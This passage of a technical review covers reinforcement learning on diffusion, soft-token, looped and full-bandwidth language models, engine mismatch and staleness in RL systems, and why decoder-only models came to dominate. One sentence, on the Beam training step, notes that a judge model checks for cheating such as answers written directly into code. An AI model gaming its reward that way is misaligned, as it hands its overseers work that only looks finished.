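These results suggest that inaccurate probabilities hold back reinforcement learning on diffusion models. They also show that the training can work without exact probabilities, since even d1, which ignores every dependence between the tokens of an answer, raised the MATH-500 score by almost five points.

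It is harder to say whether a causal model would have gained more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the causal model from the experiments with random rewards, gained three times as much on MATH-500 as LLaDA did, but those experiments suggest that most of the difference could come from its pretraining. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a causal model closer to LLaDA in size and general purpose, on GSM8K and similar problems. They report that training it with ordinary tokens could make its performance collapse, both on the training task and elsewhere, so exact probabilities evidently don't guarantee a stable run.

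A fairer comparison would use a causal model and a diffusion model converted from it, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Dream 7B. StepMerge raised Dream 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 80%. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with the same rewards would show how much the layout mattered, although Dream 7B also received extra training during its conversion.

### Hints in the middle of an answer

Diffusion models may have an advantage on hard problems. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. For such groups, Zhao and colleagues cut a known solution into chunks, place some of them at their proper positions in the masked answer and let the model fill in the rest. They leave out the final answer so that the model can't copy it. They then check the new answers and replace some of the wrong answers in the group with correct new ones.

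Fixing parts of a worked solution in the output as hints reduced the number of groups in which every sampled answer was wrong by about 60%. Together with supervised training on shortened solutions, it raised LLaDA's accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on MATH-500. Partial hints worked better than complete solutions, probably because the model still wrote part of the reasoning itself. A causal decoder can continue from the first lines of a solution, but it can't take a fixed later line into account unless that line is also in the prompt. Unlike ordinary RLVR, the method needs worked solutions.

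### Larger diffusion models

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, applied reinforcement learning to two much larger diffusion models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. They call their system the first large-scale reinforcement learning framework for diffusion language models. They use the evidence lower bound in place of the exact log-probability, but compute it block by block. An attention mask lets each block attend only to itself and earlier blocks, so one pass can score all the blocks at a given level of masking.

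In its slower, more accurate mode, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 over 33 benchmarks. Its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, averaged 72.4, and two causal models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-flash-2.0, averaged 73.1 and 71.5. On AIME 2025, the new model solved 63.3% of the problems and its predecessor solved 60.0%. Bie and colleagues had also trained the model to correct tokens it had already generated, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of these modest gains.

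DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.8 billion for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team converted it from the causal model Gemma 4, using less than 10% of the original model's training tokens. DiffusionGemma fills each block of 256 tokens with random tokens, then refines the block in about 12 passes on average. It is not strictly a masked diffusion model, because it starts from random tokens rather than masks. Supervised training taught the model to generate text this way, and a second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to finish in fewer passes. It writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one GPU, but its answers are not quite as good as Gemma 4's.

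Reinforcement learning on large diffusion models is therefore practical, although neither project measured its contribution separately. Both models also use part of the causal layout, since they write their blocks from left to right. DiffusionGemma stores finished blocks in a key-value cache under causal attention. DiffusionGemma can finalise the tokens within a block in any order, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes its behaviour across several blocks as closer to that of an autoregressive transformer.

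Some diffusion models are still not trained with reinforcement learning. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* gives this as a possible reason why the 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA remains weaker than strong causal models.

### Continuous thoughts

In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model reasons by feeding the vector from its last layer straight back in as the next input, without choosing a token at each step. It returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. A related technique, soft thinking, feeds back a mixture of token vectors weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "11" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1, the next input is 0.9 times the vector for "11" plus 0.1 times the vector for "12". This is meant to let the model keep several possibilities open instead of committing to one.

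Both methods generate thoughts without randomness. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that soft thinking is deterministic once the context is fixed, which prevents the model from exploring different lines of reasoning. If a program sampled sixteen answers to one prompt, all sixteen would follow the same thoughts and differ only in the final tokens, so comparing good answers with bad ones would not show which thoughts were better.

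A program could instead backpropagate from the answer through all the continuous thoughts, since no random draw interrupts the gradient. But it would have to keep every step in memory and process the steps in sequence. Butt and colleagues report that this limited Coconut to six thoughts, and that Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from.

Their own solution is to add random noise to each soft token. If h is the vector before the noise, h̃ the vector after it and σ the size of the noise, the log-probability of a thought is

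log p(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²) + a constant.

This is a probability density, since the vectors are continuous, but the policy gradient works the same way. A simple example uses a single number in place of a vector, with h = 1.0 and σ = 0.3. If the noise gives 1.3 and the answer is right, an update might move h to 1.1. The distance from the sampled value then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the importance ratio is about 1.32. Training therefore moves the model's hidden vectors towards the noisy versions that led to correct answers.

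Adding noise also means that scoring takes little compute. The program stores the noisy vectors, feeds them back in and computes every h in one parallel pass, as it would with tokens. This let Butt and colleagues train models to reason over hundreds of soft tokens. They used Llama and Qwen models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with 32 samples per prompt.

With one attempt per problem, models trained on soft tokens did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts, the soft-token models did better on average, so they kept more of the variety that RLVR often removes. These models worked best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens after training. In these experiments, training on soft tokens helped preserve variety, but reasoning in vectors had no advantage of its own.

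Two other methods, SofT-GRPO and Latent-GRPO, add the noise to the token scores before mixing the tokens. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) finds that unmodified GRPO is unstable on latent reasoning, for three reasons. Noise can push the vectors into regions where the network can no longer use them. The noisy sampling doesn't quite match what the update optimizes. And if several chains of thought are correct, learning from all of them at once can hurt training, perhaps because a blend of two good chains isn't necessarily good. With a fix for each problem, training gave stable gains and much shorter chains than GRPO on written reasoning.

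Hidden vectors that pass directly from the last layer to the first, as in Coconut, have no probability unless the method adds noise to them. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) lets the model use such vectors while sampling, but avoids this problem by computing the importance ratio only where the model writes text. The reward then affects the hidden steps only through the text around them.

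### Looped transformers

A looped transformer does extra hidden computation but still samples tokens. It runs the same stack of layers several times before choosing each token. *LoopRPT* (2026) describes this as a hidden state that the network updates K times, with only the final state determining the next token's probabilities. Ouro, a family of such models, uses four loops. The policy gradient applies unchanged because every random choice is still a token with an exact probability. A program can also score a finished answer in one parallel pass over its tokens, although with four loops the pass takes four times as much computation as one run of the stack.

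Even so, the gains from reinforcement learning have been small. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO raised the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.15 to 62.32. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) also finds that GRPO has not substantially improved models with latent reasoning, and proposes giving credit to the intermediate loops as well as the last one. An earlier method used another language model to judge the intermediate states of Huginn, a model that repeats a block of its layers, and raised Huginn's score on GSM8K by about 4 points.

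Exact probabilities do not guarantee large gains, but the Ouro result is only weak evidence that looping hinders reinforcement learning. The run was about a hundredth as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, and it started from a version of Ouro that its developers had already trained to reason. A model without looping, of the same size and starting accuracy, might have improved just as little.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

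In an ordinary transformer, only the sampled token returns from the top of the network to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits. The model also stores keys and values from earlier positions, but each layer can use only those from its own level. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, which appeared in August 2026, return the last layer's hidden state as well. The next input combines the two:

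input = (W₁ h) ⊙ σ(W₂ e)

Here h is the previous hidden state, e is the vector for the sampled token, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The token acts as a gate on the hidden state. The model still writes ordinary text, and the change adds less than 1% to the computation of a normal step.

Pretraining is harder because each position now depends on the finished hidden state of the previous one. Processing the positions in sequence would lose the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train, so Wang and colleagues approximate the sequence with several parallel passes. For the text "5 + 6", the first pass computes a hidden state for each token as usual. The second pass shifts these states one place to the right, so that "+" receives the state of "5" and "6" receives the state of "+",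 and runs the network again on all positions together. But the state that "6" receives was computed before "+" received the state of "5", so a third pass is needed to give "6" the updated state. In general, k passes cover a chain of k − 1 steps.

Extra passes require more compute, so about 75% of the training uses one pass, 22% uses two and 3% uses three. The whole run takes 1.28 times the usual compute. The small share of three-pass training kept the hidden states stable over hundreds of tokens. Without it, they became unstable once the chain ran longer than in training.

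The table compares instruction-tuned models with 1 billion parameters. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and each model gets three attempts per problem.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth | 400 billion | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 |
| Full-bandwidth, two passes over the prompt | 400 billion | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
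| Ordinary transformer | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

With two passes over the prompt, the full-bandwidth model beat the ordinary one on all four tests and came close to the model with 2.5 times as many tokens. Before instruction tuning, it also often wrote shorter solutions, as expected if some intermediate results stay in the hidden state. This effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that reason entirely in text.

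Huang, He and colleagues (2026) face the same obstacle in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, which similarly passes a hidden state from one token to the next. Their parallel approximation roughly doubles the computation per training token. At equal total computation, their models of 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters still predicted text better than ordinary transformers.

Wang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning. Sampling would be no harder than usual, and the program could record each token's probability as the model writes. But an update needs the gradient of those probabilities, and changing the parameters would change every hidden state. To score token 10,000 exactly, the program would have to recompute the first hidden state, feed it to the second position and continue through the whole answer, which would take as many sequential steps as sampling.

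They suggest two ways around this, which they describe as "hypothetical only and unverified by experiments". One is to reuse the hidden states from sampling, so that a single pass is enough. This introduces a bias, because the old parameters produced those states without noise, and the new parameters would produce different ones. Soft tokens avoid the bias, even though the program stores those vectors as well, because each vector is sampled with noise. The current model could also have sampled the same vector, with a probability the program can compute.

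The other suggestion is a few parallel passes, as in pretraining. In a test on four solutions with an average length of 420 tokens, three passes recovered the stored keys and values to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Using three passes instead of 10,000 steps would make long answers practical. But small errors in token probabilities multiply over a long answer and could distort its importance ratio. Three passes also carry the gradient back through at most two steps of feedback. If a hidden state early in the solution helped the model succeed much later, the update could credit it only through attention, not through the new channel the design adds.

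## Measurements of the training systems

A causal model must generate an answer one token at a time, but it can score the finished answer in a single pass. In practice, different programs do the two jobs, often on different machines. Sampling usually takes most of the time, and small differences in the token probabilities the two programs compute can make training collapse.

### One step of training

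Reflection, an AI company, trained its model Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

In each step, an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly for many requests at once, samples several trajectories for each task. When the model calls a tool, an isolated computer environment runs the command and returns the result. A verifier then scores the outcome, for example by running tests, and on some tasks a separate judge model checks for cheating, such as answers written directly into the code. A training engine recomputes the log-probability of every sampled token in the scored trajectories and updates the weights. The inference GPUs then load the new weights and continue sampling.

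Beam used up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training, so about 82% of its GPUs were used for sampling. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller run that used 16 of its 24 GPUs (about 67%) for sampling. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) used 48 of 128 GPUs (37.5%) to sample from a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Time spent on sampling

Sampling is slow mainly because, for each new token, a GPU has to read the model's active weights and the stored keys and values from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 14 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second takes almost 5 milliseconds to read it, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 47 seconds. Scoring that answer is faster because the GPU can apply each weight it reads to all 10,000 tokens at once.

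When a GPU samples many answers together, it uses each read of the weights for all of them. Piché and colleagues found that the output of one GPU rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, measured how much of the training time sampling took for 32-billion-parameter models. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, it took 91% for mathematics and 84% for code. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. Other measurements at the 16,000-token limit are lower. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that sampling used 70% of computational resources, and the timings in *TAILROLL* (2026) for a 14-billion-parameter model imply that it took 62% of the time, or 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step. Sampling's share depends on the model, the problems and the software, but it was the largest in all three studies.

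A few very long answers can slow synchronous training, because the update waits for the last answer in the batch. *APRIL* (2025) found that more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while some ran close to the limit of 32,768. In measurements by He and colleagues, the first GPU to finish stood idle for about 76% of the sampling phase. The GPUs still working also become less efficient, because they read all the weights to extend only a few remaining answers.

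Trajectory durations vary even more in tasks with tools. The median Beam trajectory took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one trajectory that had taken more than six hours.

### Two engines, two probabilities

The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained produced the samples. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption can fail even when the inference and training engines use the same weights. For certain tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

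Most gaps between the two engines' log-probabilities are tiny, but they can add up over a long answer. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.0005 per token, always in the same direction, the difference over 8,000 tokens is 4, so one engine assigns the whole answer about 55 (e⁴) times the probability that the other does. If the direction varied randomly from token to token, the typical difference would be only about 0.045, or a probability ratio of 1.05.

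Beam's figures lie between these cases. Just after a restart, when both engines had the same weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was 0.000087 per token. This is the average difference in log-probability after positive and negative differences cancel. Over 8,000 tokens it adds up to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.

The gaps come from rounding. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, no matter how many times the program repeats the addition. If the program first adds 0.003 three times and then adds that sum to 1, it gets about 1.0078. Real engines often add in higher precision, but the order of addition still affects the result.

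In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation within inference engines to the number of requests they handle at once, according to Willison (2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this number changes how the GPU divides long sums into blocks, which changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues add other causes, including different types of GPU and different ways of splitting a model across GPUs.

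### Remedies for the mismatch

Yao and colleagues correct the update with truncated importance sampling, which scales each token's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities in the training and inference engines at the same model weights, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.05 in the training engine and 0.01 in the inference engine counts twice as much instead of five times as much.

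The cap introduces some bias, but the exact correction can be too noisy to use. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a bound on this noise for one trained model. The bound was more than twenty times as large with exact correction as with no correction.

A fixed cap also affects uncertain tokens most. If the engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of two, the ratio of their probabilities can be 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the difference in odds instead, which gave the best average accuracy on all three models they tested.

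In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the rounding error by replacing BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 spaces its values eight times as finely and covers a much smaller range. In the rounding example, both orders of addition give about 1.0088 in FP16. On real answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16.

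The comparison of remedies used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different software framework.

| Number format and method | Highest accuracy on the training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
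| BF16, GRPO with capped token ratios | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO without answers whose overall ratio is too large | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also scored higher on AIME 2024, at 39% against 34% for the stable BF16 method. With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference, and even a plain policy gradient with importance ratios worked well. Qi and colleagues saw similar benefits on models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. They caution that very large models might exceed the range of FP16.

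Raising precision only in the inference engine also prevented collapse, but 32-bit sampling was almost three times slower. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra scoring pass in common implementations of importance-ratio corrections adds about 25% to the computation needed for training, not counting sampling.

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to write GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order, regardless of the number of requests. These make an inference engine's results repeatable, but the training engine can still compute different ones. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a run that also matched the training engine to the inference engine, bit for bit. The divergence was exactly zero, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned a higher reward over 100 steps than it did with mismatched engines. The mismatch is therefore avoidable, although Qi and colleagues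 warn that deterministic inference is considerably slower.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding errors are more harmful in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. If the router gives two experts nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one it chooses, which changes the rest of the computation.

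In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20 million tokens with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and processed them again in a training engine. About 10% of the routers chose different experts the second time, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the generation and training engines was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

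Routing replay records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. This halved the divergence between the two engines. The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematics problems, with one update per batch of samples.

| Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | At step 60 |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | 66.2 | At step 105 |
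| GRPO with routing replay | 71.8 | None in 180 steps |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | None in 180 steps |

Routing replay slowed training by only 3.45%. It also prevented a collapse on multi-turn software tasks, where the final score rose from 31.8% to 38.6%.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which uses one averaged ratio per answer, also avoided collapse. With eight updates per batch, GRPO alone scored 48.8 and collapsed, while GSPO scored 66.8, GRPO with replay 68.1, and GSPO with replay 69.0. The differences between these last three methods are small for single runs, so choosing among them matters less than using one of them.

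Several laboratories used routing replay in 2026. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. The Instella-MoE team combined it with capped token ratios, and Reflection combined it with 32-bit arithmetic in the most sensitive parts of Beam.

### Training on slightly old samples

Asynchronous systems avoid the wait for long answers by sampling and training at the same time. The training engine updates the model as soon as it has enough finished answers, so some samples come from older versions. This lag is called staleness.

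*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that limits staleness by holding back new requests when sampling gets too far ahead of training. Fu and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four model versions for code and eight for mathematics. When new weights arrive, the inference engine stops, recomputes its stored keys and values, and continues the unfinished answers, so one answer can contain text from several versions. They also changed the PPO objective to limit movement away from a recent model, because staying close to an old one would slow learning. Training was up to 2.77 times as fast as with synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, and the final models were as good or better.

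PipelineRL also changes the weights partway through an answer, but it keeps the old keys and values to save time. This moved the sampling probabilities only slightly further from those of the current model. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of sampling, though Piché and colleagues partly estimated the conventional system's speed. With 64 updates per round, conventional training diverged. Some tokens in PipelineRL were about 50 updates old, but the importance ratios stayed as even as in conventional training with eight updates per round. The later tokens of each answer came from newer weights, which probably explains why the old tokens did little harm.

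Beam's sampled tokens were five versions old on average. The median divergence between the engines was 0.00022 per token, compared with 0.000087 just after a restart. Over 8,000 tokens, the lower divergence compounds to a probability ratio of about 2 and the higher one to about 6. Reflection measured four sources of staleness and found that the largest was differences between trajectories in the same group. These differences cause staleness because quick attempts at a task have to wait for slower ones before GRPO can compare them.

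Stale answers can be less accurate because they tend to come from harder problems. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update. *DORA* (2026) found that answers from the current model were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one version old. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was less than 0.6 percentage points. These figures don't measure how well a model learns from stale answers.

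Too much staleness can still destabilize training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that staleness widens the mismatch between the engines and threatens the later stages of a run, and proposes tighter limits on updates from older tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule that leaves out any token whose importance ratio is too far from 1. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits, and penalizes the second kind more heavily. Its filter improved accuracy while keeping most of the speed.

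Rounding errors and old weights may need different corrections. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found that a correction that stabilizes training against one can fail against the other. The experiments used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

### What a faster sampler could save

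Token-by-token sampling itself causes the long series of dependent steps. Adding GPUs can produce more answers at once but does much less to speed up a single long answer. Synchronous scheduling causes most of the idle time, and the engines cause the numerical mismatch, so better software can remove much of both. Staleness comes partly from software and partly from sampling. The software is designed not to wait for answers to finish, which matters only because some take so long.

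These problems also apply to encoder-decoders and prefix models, which sample in the same way. Beam's reuse of stored text is the strongest measured support for a single causal stack. In conversations with tools, the inference engine found more than 94% of the input tokens in its cache. A model that reread the whole history at every turn would have processed more than 16 times as many input tokens. Reflection did not measure how much computation this input took, so the effect on total computation is unknown. Frequent weight updates reduce the advantage, because Beam reprocesses the earlier text at the first turn after each update.

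A model that assigns probabilities token by token can still generate several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a method that needs less compute proposes several tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass and discards those that fail. This is possible because a causal model can score many tokens in parallel. Speculative decoding preserves the model's sampling distribution.

He and colleagues used the model's earlier answers to the same problem as proposals. Between 75% and 95% of the tokens were reusable, because the model changes little between visits to a problem. Together with better scheduling, this made the whole training process up to 2.6 times as fast. *TailSieve* (2026) found that predicting several tokens at once shortened sampling more than its improved scheduling did, but it did not time the updates.

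Faster sampling shortens the whole training step by a smaller percentage than it shortens sampling. *TAILROLL* cut sampling time by 33.9% and step time by 22.0%. Even instantaneous sampling would make a step 2.6 times as fast if sampling takes 62% of the step, and 11 times as fast if it takes 91%.

Diffusion models have not yet been shown to need less total GPU time than causal models for this kind of training. DiffusionGemma's 1,500 tokens per second is a text generation speed, and Raajesh and colleagues compared the training time of their method only with that of another diffusion method. Faster sampling could also make the updates slower. If a step with a causal model takes 70 minutes of sampling and 30 of training, a diffusion model that samples five times as fast needs only 14 minutes for sampling. But if it needs 16 scoring passes instead of one, training could take 480 minutes. With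 exact scoring in one pass of twice the length, training would take about 60 minutes and the whole step 74. A fair test would measure the total GPU time that each kind of model needs to reach the same accuracy.

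## The historical record of decoder dominance after 2022

Most builders of large language models had settled on decoder-only models before anyone had shown that reinforcement learning could turn such a model into a useful general assistant.

| Date | Event | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 | Decoder-only |
| 2021 to April 2022 | Other companies present seven more very large models, including Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM | Decoder-only |
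| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT results | RLHF on GPT-3, an existing decoder |
| May to July 2022 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University train GLM-130B | One stack that reads the prompt in both directions |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Decoder-only |
| 2023 | Llama, Baichuan, InternLM and other open families appear | Decoder-only |
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI gets its first strong reasoning results, unpublished | Existing pretrained models |
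| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Not published |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | RLVR on an existing decoder |
| 2026 | Reflection trains Beam, and Google DeepMind builds DiffusionGemma | Causal; diffusion, converted from a causal model |

The seven models in the second row are the ones Wang and colleagues cited in April 2022 as recent record-breaking decoders. InstructGPT's paper came out a month before PaLM's, too late to have influenced the design of a model with 540 billion parameters.

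The dates don't quite exclude an influence inside OpenAI. Its researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019, so the company knew the method when it built GPT-3. But GPT-2 was already a decoder. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) traces the GPT models back further, to the company's early work on scaling recurrent networks, an older design that also processes text one step at a time.

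RLVR for long reasoning came even later. Pachocki writes that a project called RLSlow made OpenAI confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes this training as unlocking an ability of pretrained models, so the pretrained models came first. OpenAI released nothing from this work until o1-preview. Before then, other laboratories had little more than rumours about it, and they had already been building decoders for years.

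Training on sampled outputs was also less central between ChatGPT and o1 than the table suggests. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a release announcement for a widely used training library, describes how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed common practice in 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model and without sampling new answers during training. It needs only the log-probabilities of finished answers, which encoder-decoders and prefix models can also compute exactly. Decoders stayed dominant through this period, so their dominance can't have depended entirely on training with sampled outputs. RLVR later made sampling important again.

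### The reasons builders gave

In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested that next-token training was common because it made a model easy to apply to many tasks. They also noted that the only reported results for most record-breaking models came from prompting, which requires no labelled examples or fine-tuning.

In 2021 the BigScience collaboration built T0, an encoder-decoder that did better on unfamiliar tasks than decoders about ten times its size. It then trained its much larger model, BLOOM, as a decoder, because decoders performed best immediately after pretraining. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* describes the team's plan to train a decoder first and later consider adapting it to read prompts in both directions.

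Yi Tay, who has worked on both kinds of model, explains in *What happened to BERT & T5?* that between 2018 and 2021 researchers moved from fine-tuning a separate model for each task to using one model for all of them. This shift made BERT obsolete because BERT is an encoder that needs a separate output layer for each task. The shift doesn't explain the decline of encoder-decoders, which can also handle any task as text.

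Tay objects to T5's training objective mainly because the model learns from too few tokens. A decoder learns from about 1,000 predictions in a 1,000-token document. T5's objective removes about 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them, so the model learns from about 150 predictions.

An encoder-decoder can switch to next-token prediction, but it still learns from fewer tokens than a decoder. Wang and colleagues explain that a model gains nothing from predicting text it has read in both directions, because the input already contains the answer. If a 1,000-token passage is split into input and output at a random point, the encoder-decoder learns from about 500 tokens on average, using about the same computation as a decoder. The decoder therefore has an advantage before any reinforcement learning begins.

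Tay also thinks that reading in both directions helps small models a lot but is "generally optional at larger scales", though he calls his evidence mostly anecdotal. In the encoder-decoder Gemma experiments, a causal mask in the encoder lowered scores by almost five points, but the model was small, so the result is consistent with Tay's view. He adds that encoder-decoders need separate fixed budgets for input and output, which wastes computation on padding when the input is short.

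Hyung Won Chung, a co-author of the 2022 comparison, worked on both kinds of model at Google before moving to OpenAI. *the bitter transformer lesson* (2024), a blog post that borrows slides from one of his talks, argues that designs with fewer built-in assumptions perform better as computing power grows. A decoder treats input and output as one sequence, processes both with the same parameters, learns from nearly every token and can store past computation. The post is only second-hand evidence of Chung's views, since it doesn't always separate his points from the blogger's.

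Tay never mentions reinforcement learning, and the post based on Chung's slides mentions it only as another field where general methods succeeded. Both posts appeared before o1, so the omission of RLVR means little. The omission of RLHF means more, because RLHF was already a standard part of training and Tay discusses how well models respond to fine-tuning after pretraining.

Pachocki gives reinforcement learning a larger role, calling RLHF "key to training early AI assistants". But he is explaining how assistants became possible, not why they have a single stack. He attributes progress in general to computing power.

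Other explanations for the success of decoders have better support. GPT-3 showed that a single stack trained on one simple objective kept improving as it grew. Before any fine-tuning, pretrained decoders responded to prompts better than other architectures did, and most developers wanted to use models without fine-tuning them. Decoders also needed less compute in long conversations.

### GLM's change of mask

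The Chinese GLM models began with two-way attention and later became causal. In *GLM*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) trained a single stack to fill in blanks. The model read the surrounding text in both directions and wrote each missing span token by token. With the same model size and data, it outperformed BERT, T5 and GPT on a wide range of tasks.

In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) scaled this design to 130 billion parameters. GPT-3, PaLM, OPT and BLOOM were all decoders, and the team deliberately chose differently. In 70% of the sequences for the blank-filling objective, the model read the beginning of a text in both directions and wrote the rest, as a prefix language model does. It scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ahead of GPT-3 and the much larger PaLM. With a one-way attention mask, it only matched GPT-3. So in mid-2022, a team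 able to train a very large model still saw good reasons to avoid a fully causal design.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *ChatGLM* that ChatGPT "further motivated" them to use supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They released ChatGLM-130B and ChatGLM-6B in March 2023. The team at first kept its attention mask, so ChatGLM-6B still read prompts in both directions. The model's training after pretraining was mostly supervised.

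ChatGLM2-6B followed in June 2023 and used causal attention throughout. Its model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*, reports that it was also trained on human preferences. Neither the card nor the later report explains why the team changed the mask, though the timing might suggest that RLHF was the reason. The report does explain several other design choices. For example, the team removed most bias terms to speed up training, and in GLM-4 it shared keys and values between attention heads to save memory during generation.

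The card emphasizes longer conversations and faster generation. The context grew from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and according to the report, a new form of attention made generation 42% faster. A causal mask would have helped with both aims, because a prefix model has to reprocess the conversation after each message. This is a plausible motive, but the team did not state it. The team also kept GLM's mixed training objective, so it did not simply copy the GPT recipe.

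Other developers had found the old mask inconvenient. Firefly, a Chinese fine-tuning tool, already supported Llama, Baichuan, InternLM and BLOOM but had put off adding ChatGLM. Firefly's *源码解析ChatGLM2多轮对话训练方法的不足,以及改进方法* lists the work needed to support the prefix mask among several reasons for the delay, and notes that ChatGLM2 had switched to one-way attention. Users raised a similar problem on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in *About the unusual attention_mask of ChatGLM*. ChatGLM-6B's tokenizer returned a grid of true and false values, while ChatGLM2-6B's returned a row of ones. One user pointed to code in two common libraries and asked whether the developers planned a fix.

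These complaints show that an unusual mask made a model harder to adopt in 2023. Firefly's developers were working on supervised fine-tuning, so this pressure to use causal models would have existed even without reinforcement learning.

### Software written for decoders

Many training libraries use the inference engine vLLM to generate samples for reinforcement learning. In Hugging Face's comparison of nine libraries, PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and OAT all need vLLM for reinforcement learning.

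*Adding support for encoder-decoder models, like T5 or BART* (shermansiu, 2023) noted in June 2023 that every model vLLM supported was decoder-only. A vLLM developer replied that encoder-decoder support was planned but would require notable changes to how the engine managed stored keys and values. In November, the same developer said the team was not actively working on it and warned that other parts of the code probably assumed a decoder too.

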